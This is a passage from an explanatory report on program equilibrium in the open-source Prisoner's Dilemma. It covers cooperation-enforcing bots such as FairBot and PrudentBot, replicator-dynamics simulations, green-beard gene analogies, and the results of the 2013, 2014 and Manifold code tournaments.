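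Danielson's reciprocal cooperator takes only the first of these steps. It refuses to cooperate with unconditional cooperators but cooperates with conditional cooperators, which tolerate unconditional ones. Koons argued that a society of reciprocal cooperators would be unstable, since people would gain by becoming more tolerant and eventually greedy. The payoffs in the program game give some support to the claim about becoming more tolerant. When *c* is 0, FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same, so authors have no reason to prefer PrudentBot.

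However, the stricter rule greatly lowers a program's payoff when few others follow it. A program that applied Koons's rule would defect against both FairBot and PrudentBot. Programs that followed this rule and exploited CooperateBots would earn more than PrudentBot only if their share *s* exceeded *f* + *p*. The condition for CliqueBot is the same, with *k* in place of *s*, although programs that follow Koons's rule could identify each other by their behavior instead of their exact text.

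PrudentBot tests whether an opponent is too tolerant by checking how it treats DefectBot alone. Barasz and colleagues also considered a program that would cooperate only after proving that the opponent cooperates with it and that nobody can exploit the opponent. This program isn't a modal agent, because it has to reason about all possible opponents at once. Barasz and colleagues left open how to study such programs.

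### The cost of reading

Philipps also objected that looking for people to exploit wastes time. His example was American department stores, which the sociologist Max Weber credited with strengthening modern capitalism. Buyers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price, so nobody had to bargain.

Analysing an opponent's code can also take a lot of computation, as with the long proof searches described earlier. The formulas can include this by subtracting *z* points whenever a program analyses an opponent, and nothing when it only compares texts. PrudentBot then earns more than CliqueBot only if *z* is below (R − P)(*f* + *p* − *k*), which is 0.4 in the mix of five programs used earlier. Above that limit, CliqueBot is the better program to submit.

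The penalty *z* for reading an opponent's code can also make DefectBot or CooperateBot the best choice. Suppose a share *f* of opponents are FairBots and the rest are DefectBots. FairBot earns 1 + *f* − *z*, DefectBot earns 1, and CooperateBot earns 2*f*. FairBot is therefore best when *f* is between *z* and 1 − *z*. The table shows the payoffs for *z* = 0.2.

| Share of FairBots | FairBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
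|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

When FairBots are rare, a program that reads its opponent's code seldom finds a partner to cooperate with. When they are very common, it seldom meets a DefectBot to guard against, and its author can avoid the payoff penalty for reading by having it always cooperate. If *z* is above 1/2, reading doesn't increase the net expected payoff for any value of *f* in this population.

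PrudentBot's second test checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. PrudentBot can skip this test if the opponent has already failed the cooperation test, so it runs the second test only against CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. If each run lowers PrudentBot's payoff by *y*, the test raises its expected payoff overall when *y*(*c* + *f* + *p*) is less than *c*(T − R). In the earlier mix, *y* must be below about 0.29. If only 2% of opponents were CooperateBots and 50% were still FairBots or PrudentBots, the limit would fall to about 0.04.

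Putting more resources into reading can also reduce errors, but a program's author gets only part of the benefit. Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators and half are DefectBots, and a better method of reading would reduce *e* from 0.10 to 0.02 without changing *m*. If every conditional cooperator used it, their lead over DefectBots would grow by 0.12, with 0.04 coming from their own smaller losses and 0.08 from the DefectBots' smaller gains. An author who adopts the method alone gets only the 0.04, so it is worth adopting only if the extra reading reduces their program's payoff by no more than 0.04.

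A program that does a limited amount of reading can get a lower payoff than one that does none. A FairBot might have enough time to find the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates but too little to find a proof that another FairBot or a PrudentBot does. It would then cooperate with CooperateBots and defect against everything else, for a payoff of R*c* + P(1 − *c*). In the mix of five programs, that is 1.2 before any deduction for reading, compared with 1.4 for DefectBot and 1.7 for a FairBot that can complete the longer proofs.

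## How the mix changes when successful programs spread

The calculations above treat the opponent mix as fixed. Over time, though, programmers tend to copy programs that score well and drop those that don't, so a program's payoff affects how common it becomes, which in turn changes the payoffs. DefectBot, for example, scores well where CooperateBots are common, but as it spreads, they become rarer and its payoff falls.

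### The replicator equation

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of this process. Let *xᵢ* be the share of program *i*, *Eᵢ* its expected payoff against the current mix, and *Ē* the average payoff in the whole population. The share changes at the rate

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*Eᵢ* − *Ē*)

The share of a program that earns 0.1 more than the average therefore grows by about 10% per unit of time. The Darwin Game worked similarly, except that the shares changed once per round.

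The equation also implies that the ratio of two programs' shares, *xᵢ*/*xⱼ*, grows at the rate *Eᵢ* − *Eⱼ*. The share of the program that earns more therefore always grows relative to the other's, even if a third program is displacing both. A program with a share of zero stays at zero, so testing whether a new program would spread requires adding a small share of it and checking whether that share grows.

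### Cooperators among DefectBots

Suppose CliqueBots with identical texts make up a share *x* of the population and the rest are DefectBots. A CliqueBot expects P + *x*(R − P), a DefectBot gets P, and the population average is P + *x*²(R − P). The CliqueBots' share therefore changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = (R − P)*x*²(1 − *x*)

This is positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, so CliqueBots always gain. But they start slowly, because only meetings between two CliqueBots give them an advantage, and such meetings are rare when *x* is small. With the payoffs used here, CliqueBots take about 103 units of time to grow from 1% to half of the population, and then fewer than 6 to reach 99%. Starting from 0.1%, they take about 1,005 units to reach half. A program with a constant lead of 1 point would grow from 1% to half in fewer than 5 units.

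The equation treats the population as infinitely large. In a real tournament, a single CliqueBot never meets a copy of itself, so it scores exactly the same as a DefectBot, and whether anyone copies it depends on luck.

A group of FairBots spreads among DefectBots at the same rate as an equally large group of identical CliqueBots, but FairBots count as one group even when their code differs, because they still cooperate with each other. Suppose ten authors each supply 1% of the population. If they write ten different CliqueBots, each program earns 1.01. If they write ten different FairBots, each earns 1.10. The FairBots together reach half of the population after about 10 units of time, while the CliqueBots take about 102.

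When two cliques with shares *x* and *y* compete, the ratio *x*/*y* grows at the rate (R − P)(*x* − *y*), so the larger clique grows proportionally faster. Both can grow at first. With shares of 30% and 20% among DefectBots, the cliques earn 1.3 and 1.2, both above the population average of 1.13. But the average soon overtakes the smaller clique's payoff, and that clique's share peaks at about 21%. By the time the larger clique has 60%, the average is 1.39, while the smaller clique earns 1.18 and has shrunk to 18%. Copying therefore tends to solve Howard's problem of incompatible texts by spreading whichever text started with the larger share.

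The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced a related test of stability in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if any small group of newcomers earns less against it than it earns against itself, or earns the same against it but less against each other than it earns against them. DefectBot fails this test in the program game. CliqueBots earn 1 against DefectBot, the same as it earns against itself, but they earn 2 against each other, while DefectBot earns 1 against them. CliqueBot passes because any program with different code earns at most 1 against it, less than the 2 it earns against itself.

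### CooperateBots among FairBots

FairBot is not evolutionarily stable, because CooperateBot does just as well in a population of FairBots. In any mix of the two, every program earns R, so their shares stay constant under the replicator equation. In a real population, the shares would still change through authors' chance decisions about what to copy, which biologists call drift. If reading an opponent's code lowers FairBot's payoff even slightly, CooperateBot will earn slightly more and its share will tend to grow.

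DefectBots can spread when the population has enough CooperateBots. Let *c* be the share of CooperateBots and *f* the share of FairBots. By the condition derived earlier, a few DefectBots gain once (T − R)*c* exceeds (R − P)*f*. With the payoffs used here, that happens once CooperateBots outnumber FairBots.

The invasion doesn't last, because DefectBots harm CooperateBots but not FairBots. If *d* is the share of DefectBots, FairBots earn *d*(P − S) more than CooperateBots. With the payoffs used here, working through the replicator equation gives

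d*f*/d*t* = *f*²*d*

so the FairBots' share never falls, even while DefectBots are spreading. Eventually FairBots outnumber CooperateBots and the DefectBots decline. The quantity 1/*f* + ln(*f*/*c*) stays constant throughout, which makes it possible to calculate how far the invasion goes. The table shows three examples, each starting with 1% DefectBots.

| FairBots at start | CooperateBots at start | Highest share of DefectBots | FairBots at end | CooperateBots at end |
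|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 1% | 62% | 38% |
| 30% | 69% | 21% | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | 94% | 93% | almost 100% | almost none |

Once the DefectBots have gone, the share of CooperateBots can drift upwards again and the cycle can repeat. If the population in the last example were only 100 programs, the five FairBots could easily die out by chance, and nothing would then stop the DefectBots.

### What PrudentBot changes

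Like DefectBots, PrudentBots exploit CooperateBots, so selection opposes any upward drift in the share of CooperateBots. If *d* is the share of DefectBots and *p* is the share of PrudentBots, FairBots earn *d*(P − S) + *p*(R − S) more than CooperateBots, which is *d* + 2*p* with the payoffs used here. Each PrudentBot therefore adds twice as much as a DefectBot to FairBots' advantage over CooperateBots.

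In a population of these four programs, PrudentBot earns at least as much as every other program, whatever the mix. Its share therefore never falls, and CooperateBots gradually disappear. DefectBots disappear too, because PrudentBot earns (R − P)(*f* + *p*) more than DefectBot even when CooperateBots are common. Only FairBots and PrudentBots remain, and they all cooperate.

PrudentBots lose their advantage over FairBots once the CooperateBots are gone. The two then earn exactly the same, so PrudentBots may drift out of the population, after which CooperateBots can drift back in. If inexperienced programmers kept writing CooperateBots, PrudentBots would keep their advantage, provided that few programs punished them for exploiting CooperateBots.

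### Secret handshakes and green beards

Economists studied small groups of cooperators of this kind before program equilibrium had a name. Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* introduced the "secret handshake" in 1990. He imagined a mutant that can send a signal without lowering its payoff and that changes its behavior when its opponent sends the signal too. In a population stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, the mutants spread because they play as before against everyone else but more efficiently against each other.

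Robson found that the handshake can bring about cooperation only temporarily in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the model above, this is because fakers, which signal but always defect, always earn more than honest signallers, which cooperate with anyone who signals. If *h* is the share of honest signallers and *g* the share of fakers, the difference is *h*(T − R) + *g*(P − S), which is *h* + *g* with the payoffs used here. Honest signallers need about 108 units of time to grow from 1% to 99% of a population otherwise made up of DefectBots. If fakers then replace the remaining 1% of DefectBots, they need only about 9 units to reach 99%.

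In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya built on Robson's paper by making the signal costly, and found that a population of defectors is still vulnerable to handshakes.

Biologists know the same problem from "green-beard" genes. William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that natural selection could favor a gene that gives its carriers a visible label and makes them recognise and help others who have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of such a label. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, explain that biologists long considered such genes improbable, partly because "falsebeards" that show the label without helping could easily invade.

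A falsebeard has the label but doesn't help. According to *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, falsebeards can arise through mutation or through recombination, which reshuffles genes between generations. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* notes that theorists therefore assume that a single gene, or several very closely linked ones, must produce both the label and the helping.

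Wu and Han studied a yeast gene that comes close to this. It produces a sticky surface protein that makes cells clump together, which slows their growth in normal conditions but protects them from acid. They mixed equal numbers of cells with the gene switched on and cells without it. After 36 hours, cells with the gene made up more than 80% of the clumps and less than 20% of the loose cells. Some cells without the gene still got into the clumps and slowed the growth of those that had it. But when cells without the gene started at about 1% of the population, they stayed near 1% in normal conditions and declined under acid stress.

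The protein is hard to fake because it both marks the cell and holds the clump together. An exact match of code is even harder to fake. A program that passes CliqueBot's comparison has the same text as CliqueBot, so it runs the same instructions and cooperates. Any edit that made it defect would also make it fail the comparison. A comment, name or signature in the code is only a label, because an author can copy it and change the rest. The shared code in the Darwin Game became such a label once Multicore found a way to keep the text without running it.

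Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. Then the only outcomes in which neither player would switch programs are the equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Their example is a test that checks a program only on a fixed set of inputs, since the program can behave differently on all others.

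Faking does less damage when cheaters mostly meet one another. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes slime-mould cells that cheat in mixed groups when a mutation disables their green-beard gene. These mutants produce few spores when they develop among their own clones, so they probably die out over time. The replicator equation used here leaves out this protection because it assumes that programs meet at random.

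### Simulations with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator equation to a set of eight programs to find out where larger mixes lead. They used the payoffs T=3, R=2, P=0 and S=−1. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1, as in the examples above, but it now raises the other player's by 3 instead of 2.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
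| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Makes the move that the opponent makes against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Makes the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a plain copier |
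| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects against it |

TitForTatBot runs the same test as the sample entry in the 2013 tournament. The next table shows what the program on the left earns in each match when DupocBot and CupodBot have the same large limit on proof length. A payoff of 2 means that both programs cooperate, 0 that both defect, 3 that only the program on the left defects, and −1 that only its opponent does.

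| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
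| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The matches marked with asterisks depend on the unsolved question about short proofs. The main analysis assumes that DupocBot doesn't find the proof it needs, so it defects while DBot and EBot cooperate.

They then listed the equilibria in which players may choose their programs at random. There are 21 basic ones, and every other equilibrium is a blend of these. They fall into three groups:

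- **Full cooperation** (16 equilibria): Players use DupocBot, either alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both. Everyone earns 2.
- **Partial cooperation** (1 equilibrium): Players use CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 games, and the average payoff is 1.5.
- **Full defection** (4 equilibria): Players use DefectBot, either alone or mixed with up to one-third OBot. Everyone earns 0.

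DupocBot is the only program that players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and its probability is never below 1/9. In the table, DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot and TitForTatBot, so it would earn more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 if CooperateBot's probability were above 2/3. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so it would earn more than 2 if TitForTatBot were more than twice as likely as DupocBot. DupocBot and TitForTatBot must therefore have a combined probability of at least 1/3, and DupocBot must have at least a third of that, which is 1/9.

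To see which group a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixes at random, with every possible mix equally likely. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 runs, only TitForTatBot did in 30, and only CooperateBot did in 7. In the other 8 runs, DupocBot was the only program left.

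Full defection is an equilibrium, but DupocBots can slowly invade it the same way CliqueBots invade DefectBots. The random starts also favor DupocBot, because when every mix of eight programs is equally likely, it starts below 1% of the population only about 7% of the time. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about populations in which programs of this kind are very rare.

### How much depends on the choice of programs

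Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other sets of programs. Every population again reached full cooperation when they removed CupodBot. When they added CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot instead, only 97.5% of populations did. DupocTrollBot cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it while DupocBot earns 0. This can make DupocBot extremely rare before DupocTrollBot dies out.

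In 23 of these runs, the population was still at full defection after a billion units of time. If DupocBot follows roughly the same equation as CliqueBots, then with these payoffs a share *x* of DupocBots needs about 1/(2*x*) units of time to recover among programs that defect against it. Its share must therefore have fallen below about one in two billion. A real population of a few thousand programs would have no DupocBots left long before the share fell that low.

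The fourth set also included CIMCIC and the related program DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's defection. Full cooperation returned in every run. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it. So a spoiler aimed at one conditional cooperator can do lasting damage to cooperation, but it does much less when there is a second conditional cooperator it doesn't recognise.

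The researchers also tried resolving the matches with asterisks the other way, so that DupocBot finds its proofs and cooperates with DBot and EBot. This added two more partly cooperative equilibria, but no population settled in either. Full cooperation emerged in 95.9% of runs, and the other 41 populations were still at full defection after a billion units of time. Oddly, letting DupocBot cooperate with more opponents made full cooperation slightly less likely.

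All four sets leave out CliqueBot, although two CliqueBots cooperate fully even when DupocBot is absent. So the finding that DupocBot is in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight programs depends partly on which programs the researchers included.

The sets also leave out PrudentBot, but Duclaux and colleagues worked out how the limited version plays, so one can calculate whether it would invade the final populations. If the short proofs it needs exist, it earns 3 against CooperateBot, 2 against DupocBot and 0 against TitForTatBot. A few PrudentBots would then spread wherever CooperateBots were more than twice as common as TitForTatBots. If the proofs don't exist, PrudentBot earns no more than DefectBot in these populations and would not spread.

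The finding that cooperation usually wins is better supported than any claim about which programs survive. But every set of programs contained one that cooperates with its own copies and that no opponent can exploit. Without such a program, the argument that cooperators can slowly invade a population of DefectBots would not apply.

### When programs learn only part of the code

In a second experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. The probabilities were highest for the true program and programs close to it.

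The researchers measured closeness in two ways. The behavioral signal is the number of opponents in the set against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic signal is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. A setting called the temperature controls how sharply the probabilities fall as distance increases.

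Transparency here means the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. If all eight programs are equally likely before the signal, identifying one takes 3 bits of information. At a transparency of 0.48, the signal supplies 1.44 of those bits on average. That leaves 1.56 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely programs.

Each program also has a caution parameter, α. For each possible opponent, the program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α. A cautious DupocBot can still be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

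For each level of caution, the researchers raised the transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Full cooperation appeared suddenly. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioral signal, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which this happened.

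| Caution | Behavioral signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. The syntactic signal supports cooperation sooner at low caution and later at high caution, so cooperation depends on which programs the signal makes hard to tell apart as well as on how much information it gives.

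Below these thresholds, populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioral signal. In those ranges the mix kept cycling among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about 20% of games.

The single sharp threshold depends on the assumption that DupocBot doesn't find the disputed proofs. If it does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at higher levels of caution cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. The change is probably also sudden partly because there are only eight programs and they all share the same α, so many of them change their moves at the same point. When the researchers averaged over the six levels of caution, cooperation rose in six steps instead of one.

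Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even at levels where no simulated population ended up in mutual defection. Heller and Mohlin (2015) studied a different kind of partial information, in which each player observes a limited amount of the partner's overall behavior. They found that defection is evolutionarily stable no matter how much the players observe, so a small group of cooperators could not invade a population of defectors.

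The fixed set of programs also means that nobody can add a ninth program that produces the same signal as DupocBot but defects. If programmers could do this at will, the theorem about undetectable replacements would apply and only mutual defection would remain. The syntactic signal seems especially easy to fake, because a small edit can reverse a program's move while leaving most of its code unchanged.

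## Which programs people and language models have submitted

Researchers chose the programs in the simulations above. Records of real contests better show which opponents a program is likely to face. LessWrong, the forum that later hosted the Darwin Game, held two tournaments of this kind in 2013 and 2014. Users of the prediction market Manifold held another, and researchers have since had language models write the programs.

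### The 2013 tournament

LessWrong member AlexMennen announced the first tournament in *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*. Each contestant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. Every program played one round against every other program and received only the opponent's code as input. The payoffs were the same as in this report. The program with the most points won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

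Each program had ten seconds to answer. A program that crashed, ran out of time or returned anything except C or D earned what it would have earned by cooperating, while its opponent earned what it would have earned against a defector. The organiser wanted nobody to gain by letting their own program fail or by tricking another program into failing.

There were 21 entries:

| Kind of entry | Number |
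|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 3 |
| Moved at random | 4 |
| Defected against every opponent | 1 |
| Defected against every opponent except the three CooperateBots | 1 |
| Other designs | 12 |

Several of the other designs ran the opponent's program. HonoreDB's entry ran the opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied the opponent. The entry that finished last, with 20 points, searched the opponent's code for particular words instead of running it. It would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code doesn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

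Another contestant, nshepperd, started from PrudentBot but removed the test that lets it exploit CooperateBots, because programs like the organiser's sample entry would have punished it for doing so. nshepperd later thought removing the test had been a mistake, because the field included three CooperateBots. A bug also made the program crash whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code.

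According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three were Margaret Sy with 39 points, rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time and the other two half the time.

This ranking came from a single run, so luck mattered a great deal. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times, with these results for some of the entries:

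| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Defected except against CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Copied the opponent unless it saw a chance to exploit it | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
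| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

Selbram wrote a DefectBot by accident. The program was supposed to copy its opponent's move, but only after checking that the opponent simulated other programs in a meaningful way. Selbram added the check so that the program would defect against CooperateBots and random programs, but in practice it never cooperated with any opponent.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and earn 0 instead of 1. The delay could lower a rival's score but didn't raise Quinn's. Quinn expected any opponent that ran the program twice to defect anyway.

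### Why defection paid

The rerun averages show how many opponents responded to what a program did. CooperateBot earns 2 from each opponent that cooperates and 0 from the rest, so its average of about 26 means about 13 opponents cooperated with it. Selbram's program earned at least 1 from each of its 20 opponents and 2 more from each that cooperated, so its average of 36.15 means about eight cooperated.

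One of those eight was the CooperateBot itself. Among the 19 other entries that both programs faced, about 13 cooperated with CooperateBot and about seven with selbram's program. Always cooperating lost CooperateBot 19 points in these games and gained it about 12, or 2 points for each of the six additional opponents that cooperated. To come out ahead, it would have needed at least ten additional opponents to cooperate. This is the earlier condition that CooperateBot beats DefectBot only if more than half of all opponents are FairBots.

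Choosing moves at random didn't help on average either. The programs that defected half the time averaged about 32, the one that defected 80% of the time averaged about 35, and the one that always defected averaged 36. Random programs can fool an opponent that tests them by simulation, but against these opponents they did better the more often they defected. Their scores also varied more from run to run, which is an advantage when only first place wins a prize.

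Quinn's entry beat constant defection even though it lost 3 points by cooperating with three CooperateBots. Apart from the CooperateBots, about seven opponents cooperated with Quinn's entry and about five with selbram's program. The two extra cooperators added 4 points, for a net gain of about 1.

Quinn's entry cooperated with CooperateBots because Quinn hoped this would fool programs that test for it. That probably explains much of the gain, although the nine-second wait may also have affected some opponents. This is a small real example of a population in which exploiting CooperateBots backfires. Quinn's entry defected against each program it fooled, which earned it 2 points where FairBot would have earned 1.

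### What the contestants expected

Many contestants had prepared for a different mix of opponents than the one they faced. In the comments on the announcement, one member proposed MimicBot, the same program as the grounded FairBot, five years before Oesterheld's paper. Another commenter predicted that among unexploitable programs, the one that achieved the most cooperation would win.

Selbram had expected many more versions of MimicBot and more mutual cooperation. BloodyShrimp said they and others had expected complex programs to outnumber simple ones. Zvi, a commenter, thought the people who tried hardest had planned for opponents who tried equally hard, and so neglected their programs' performance against very simple ones.

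Two people who submitted CooperateBots had also relied on the public discussion. One saw far more interest in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting weak programs, and guessed that every program would cooperate with CooperateBot. The other implemented the strategies proposed in the comments in Python and ran them against each other. CooperateBot did fairly well, losing mostly to random programs and DefectBots. But the strategies people discussed weren't representative of the ones they submitted.

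One contestant, a member called wubbles, announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. After the tournament, somebody pointed out that the submitted program instead defected only against those programs.

The entrants were forum members willing to write Scheme, a language that put many people off. One entrant who submitted a CooperateBot had designed more complex programs but didn't know Scheme well enough to write them in the time available. Zvi expected a second tournament to look different, because programs that detect random opponents and defect against them are easy to write. The 21 entries are therefore better evidence of what people submit to a new contest with a small prize than of what experienced authors would submit.

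### Repeated games in 2014

The 2014 tournament changed the game by having programs play each opponent 100 times in a row and by not letting them read its code. Instead, each program could run its opponent from any starting position, including an invented history of earlier moves, and see what the opponent did. The language was Haskell, and the payoffs were T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0.

After every program had played every other one, the organiser eliminated the lower-scoring half and repeated the process with the rest until one program was left or there was a tie. The organiser ran this whole tournament 1,000 times.

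There were 11 entries. Two were by the same author, because the organiser entered both an original program and its replacement. Only one entry was a plain DefectBot. Most of the others built on tit for tat and used simulation to adjust it. DavidMonRoBot, for instance, tested whether its opponent would punish defection. It played tit for tat against opponents that seemed able to respond, and looked for profitable defections against the rest.

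CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place overall. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, they shared the win with a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. All three cooperated with each other throughout the final. In five other runs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared the win without VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot.

TatForTit won the remaining 32 runs by defecting just before its opponents did. Against CheeseBot it defected in round 98, and both then defected in the last two rounds, so TatForTit won 298 to 293. Against DavidMonRoBot it first defected in round 99 and won 300 to 295.

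DefectBot never survived the first stage. Two programs that cooperate for 100 rounds earn 300 points each, whereas DefectBot earns 104 against tit for tat. In the 2013 game, a defector could collect 3 points from an opponent and never meet it again, but here it could exploit most opponents only once before they began to defect too.

Simulation helped with a weakness of tit for tat, which can't punish a defection in the last round. CheeseBot's author described a simple program that does so in advance:

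1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate what the opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players cooperated until then. If it would defect, or if the simulation takes too long, defect.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that plans to defect at the end loses more from three rounds of punishment than it gains by defecting, so its best plan is to cooperate in every round. Two copies of the program can also simulate each other without looping forever, because the simulated copy is already in round 99 or 100 and doesn't run its own simulation.

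It isn't clear how much the ability to run opponents affected the results. DavidMonRoBot's author noted that only three opponents had triggered the program's special code for exploiting them, and thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well. The tournament drew on an even smaller group than the 2013 tournament, and its programs could use past moves to build cooperation, which isn't possible in a one-shot game.

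### Programs of at most 240 characters

The third contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, took place on Manifold, where users bet play money on the outcomes of questions. The organiser, Isaac King, asked for short JavaScript programs. Each program could read its opponent's code, run it, and see the history of earlier moves. A match lasted between 1 and 100 games, with the payoffs used here, and King divided the points by the number of games. Every program also played itself.

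People could submit three programs each, but at most one could be private. Authors therefore knew much of the opponent mix before the deadline, and some wrote programs with prepared responses to particular opponents. One of these, by Benjamin Cosman, came second with 80 points, and one by Daniel Filan, which seemed to work similarly, came third with 76.7.

Of the 62 submissions, the organiser excluded eight before the start, mostly because they changed variables that other programs could use, and removed 12 more for errors or invalid answers. These 20 made up 32% of the submissions, close to Oesterheld's guess that perhaps 30% of tournament entries don't work. The organiser restarted the tournament after each removal, so the invalid entries didn't remain as easy targets for other programs.

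The winner was a user called Multicore, which was also the name of the player who won the Darwin Game. Multicore's program scored 85.5 out of a possible 126, slightly more than the 84 that every program would have earned if all had cooperated. It worked as follows:

1. Simulate the opponent's move in the current game.
2. Simulate its moves in the next two games, supposing that Multicore's program defects twice in a row.
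3. If the three simulated moves are C, D and D, play tit for tat.
4. Otherwise, defect, unless the opponent is the program itself.

The test identifies opponents that cooperate at first but punish defection. The program cooperated with tit for tat and exploited CooperateBot and most programs that ignored its moves.

Some opponents tried to detect simulation by checking the name of the function that was running them, because the organiser's simulation function had a different name from the one used in real matches. Multicore wrote a replacement simulation function that looked like a real match, and fitted it into the 240 characters.

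A few entries were meant to help another program win. A user called roma submitted programs that cooperated only with certain opponents, including Multicore's program. roma had decided that it was more profitable to pick a good program, improve its chances and bet on it. Multicore said they hadn't arranged this. According to Multicore's analysis, the order of the top five would have been the same without such help.

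The next table compares this field with the one from 2013. The payoffs were the same in both, although the 2013 games weren't repeated. The table's 2013 entry for DefectBot is selbram's program.

| | 2013 reruns | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| How often opponents cooperated with CooperateBot | 65% | 50% |
| How often opponents cooperated with DefectBot | 40% | 18% |
| CooperateBot's points per match | 1.31 | 1.01 |
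| DefectBot's points per match | 1.81 | 1.36 |
| Best program's points per match | 1.85 | 2.03 |

CooperateBot earned less than DefectBot in both contests because neither field was responsive enough. For CooperateBot to earn more, the gap between the first two rows would have had to exceed 50 percentage points. DefectBot finished close to the top in 2013 but only 26th out of 42 on Manifold, where it could exploit far fewer opponents. Tit for tat came tenth there, with 1.58 points per match. The repeated games help explain this, since even a program that can't analyse code can stop cooperating after the first defection.

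Manifold also hosts the rules for a three-round sequel. The organiser would publish all programs after each round and keep them in the field, so from the second round on, players could read the code of some of the programs they would face. The organiser also asked players not to collude. During preparations, Multicore found that simulations of even simple programs often exceeded the 200-millisecond time limit, so a strategy based on the official simulation function would have been unreliable.

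### Language models as readers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can analyse and write programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well these models understand strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The test used 239 strategies from the Axelrod library, a public collection named after Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran well-known tournaments of the game.

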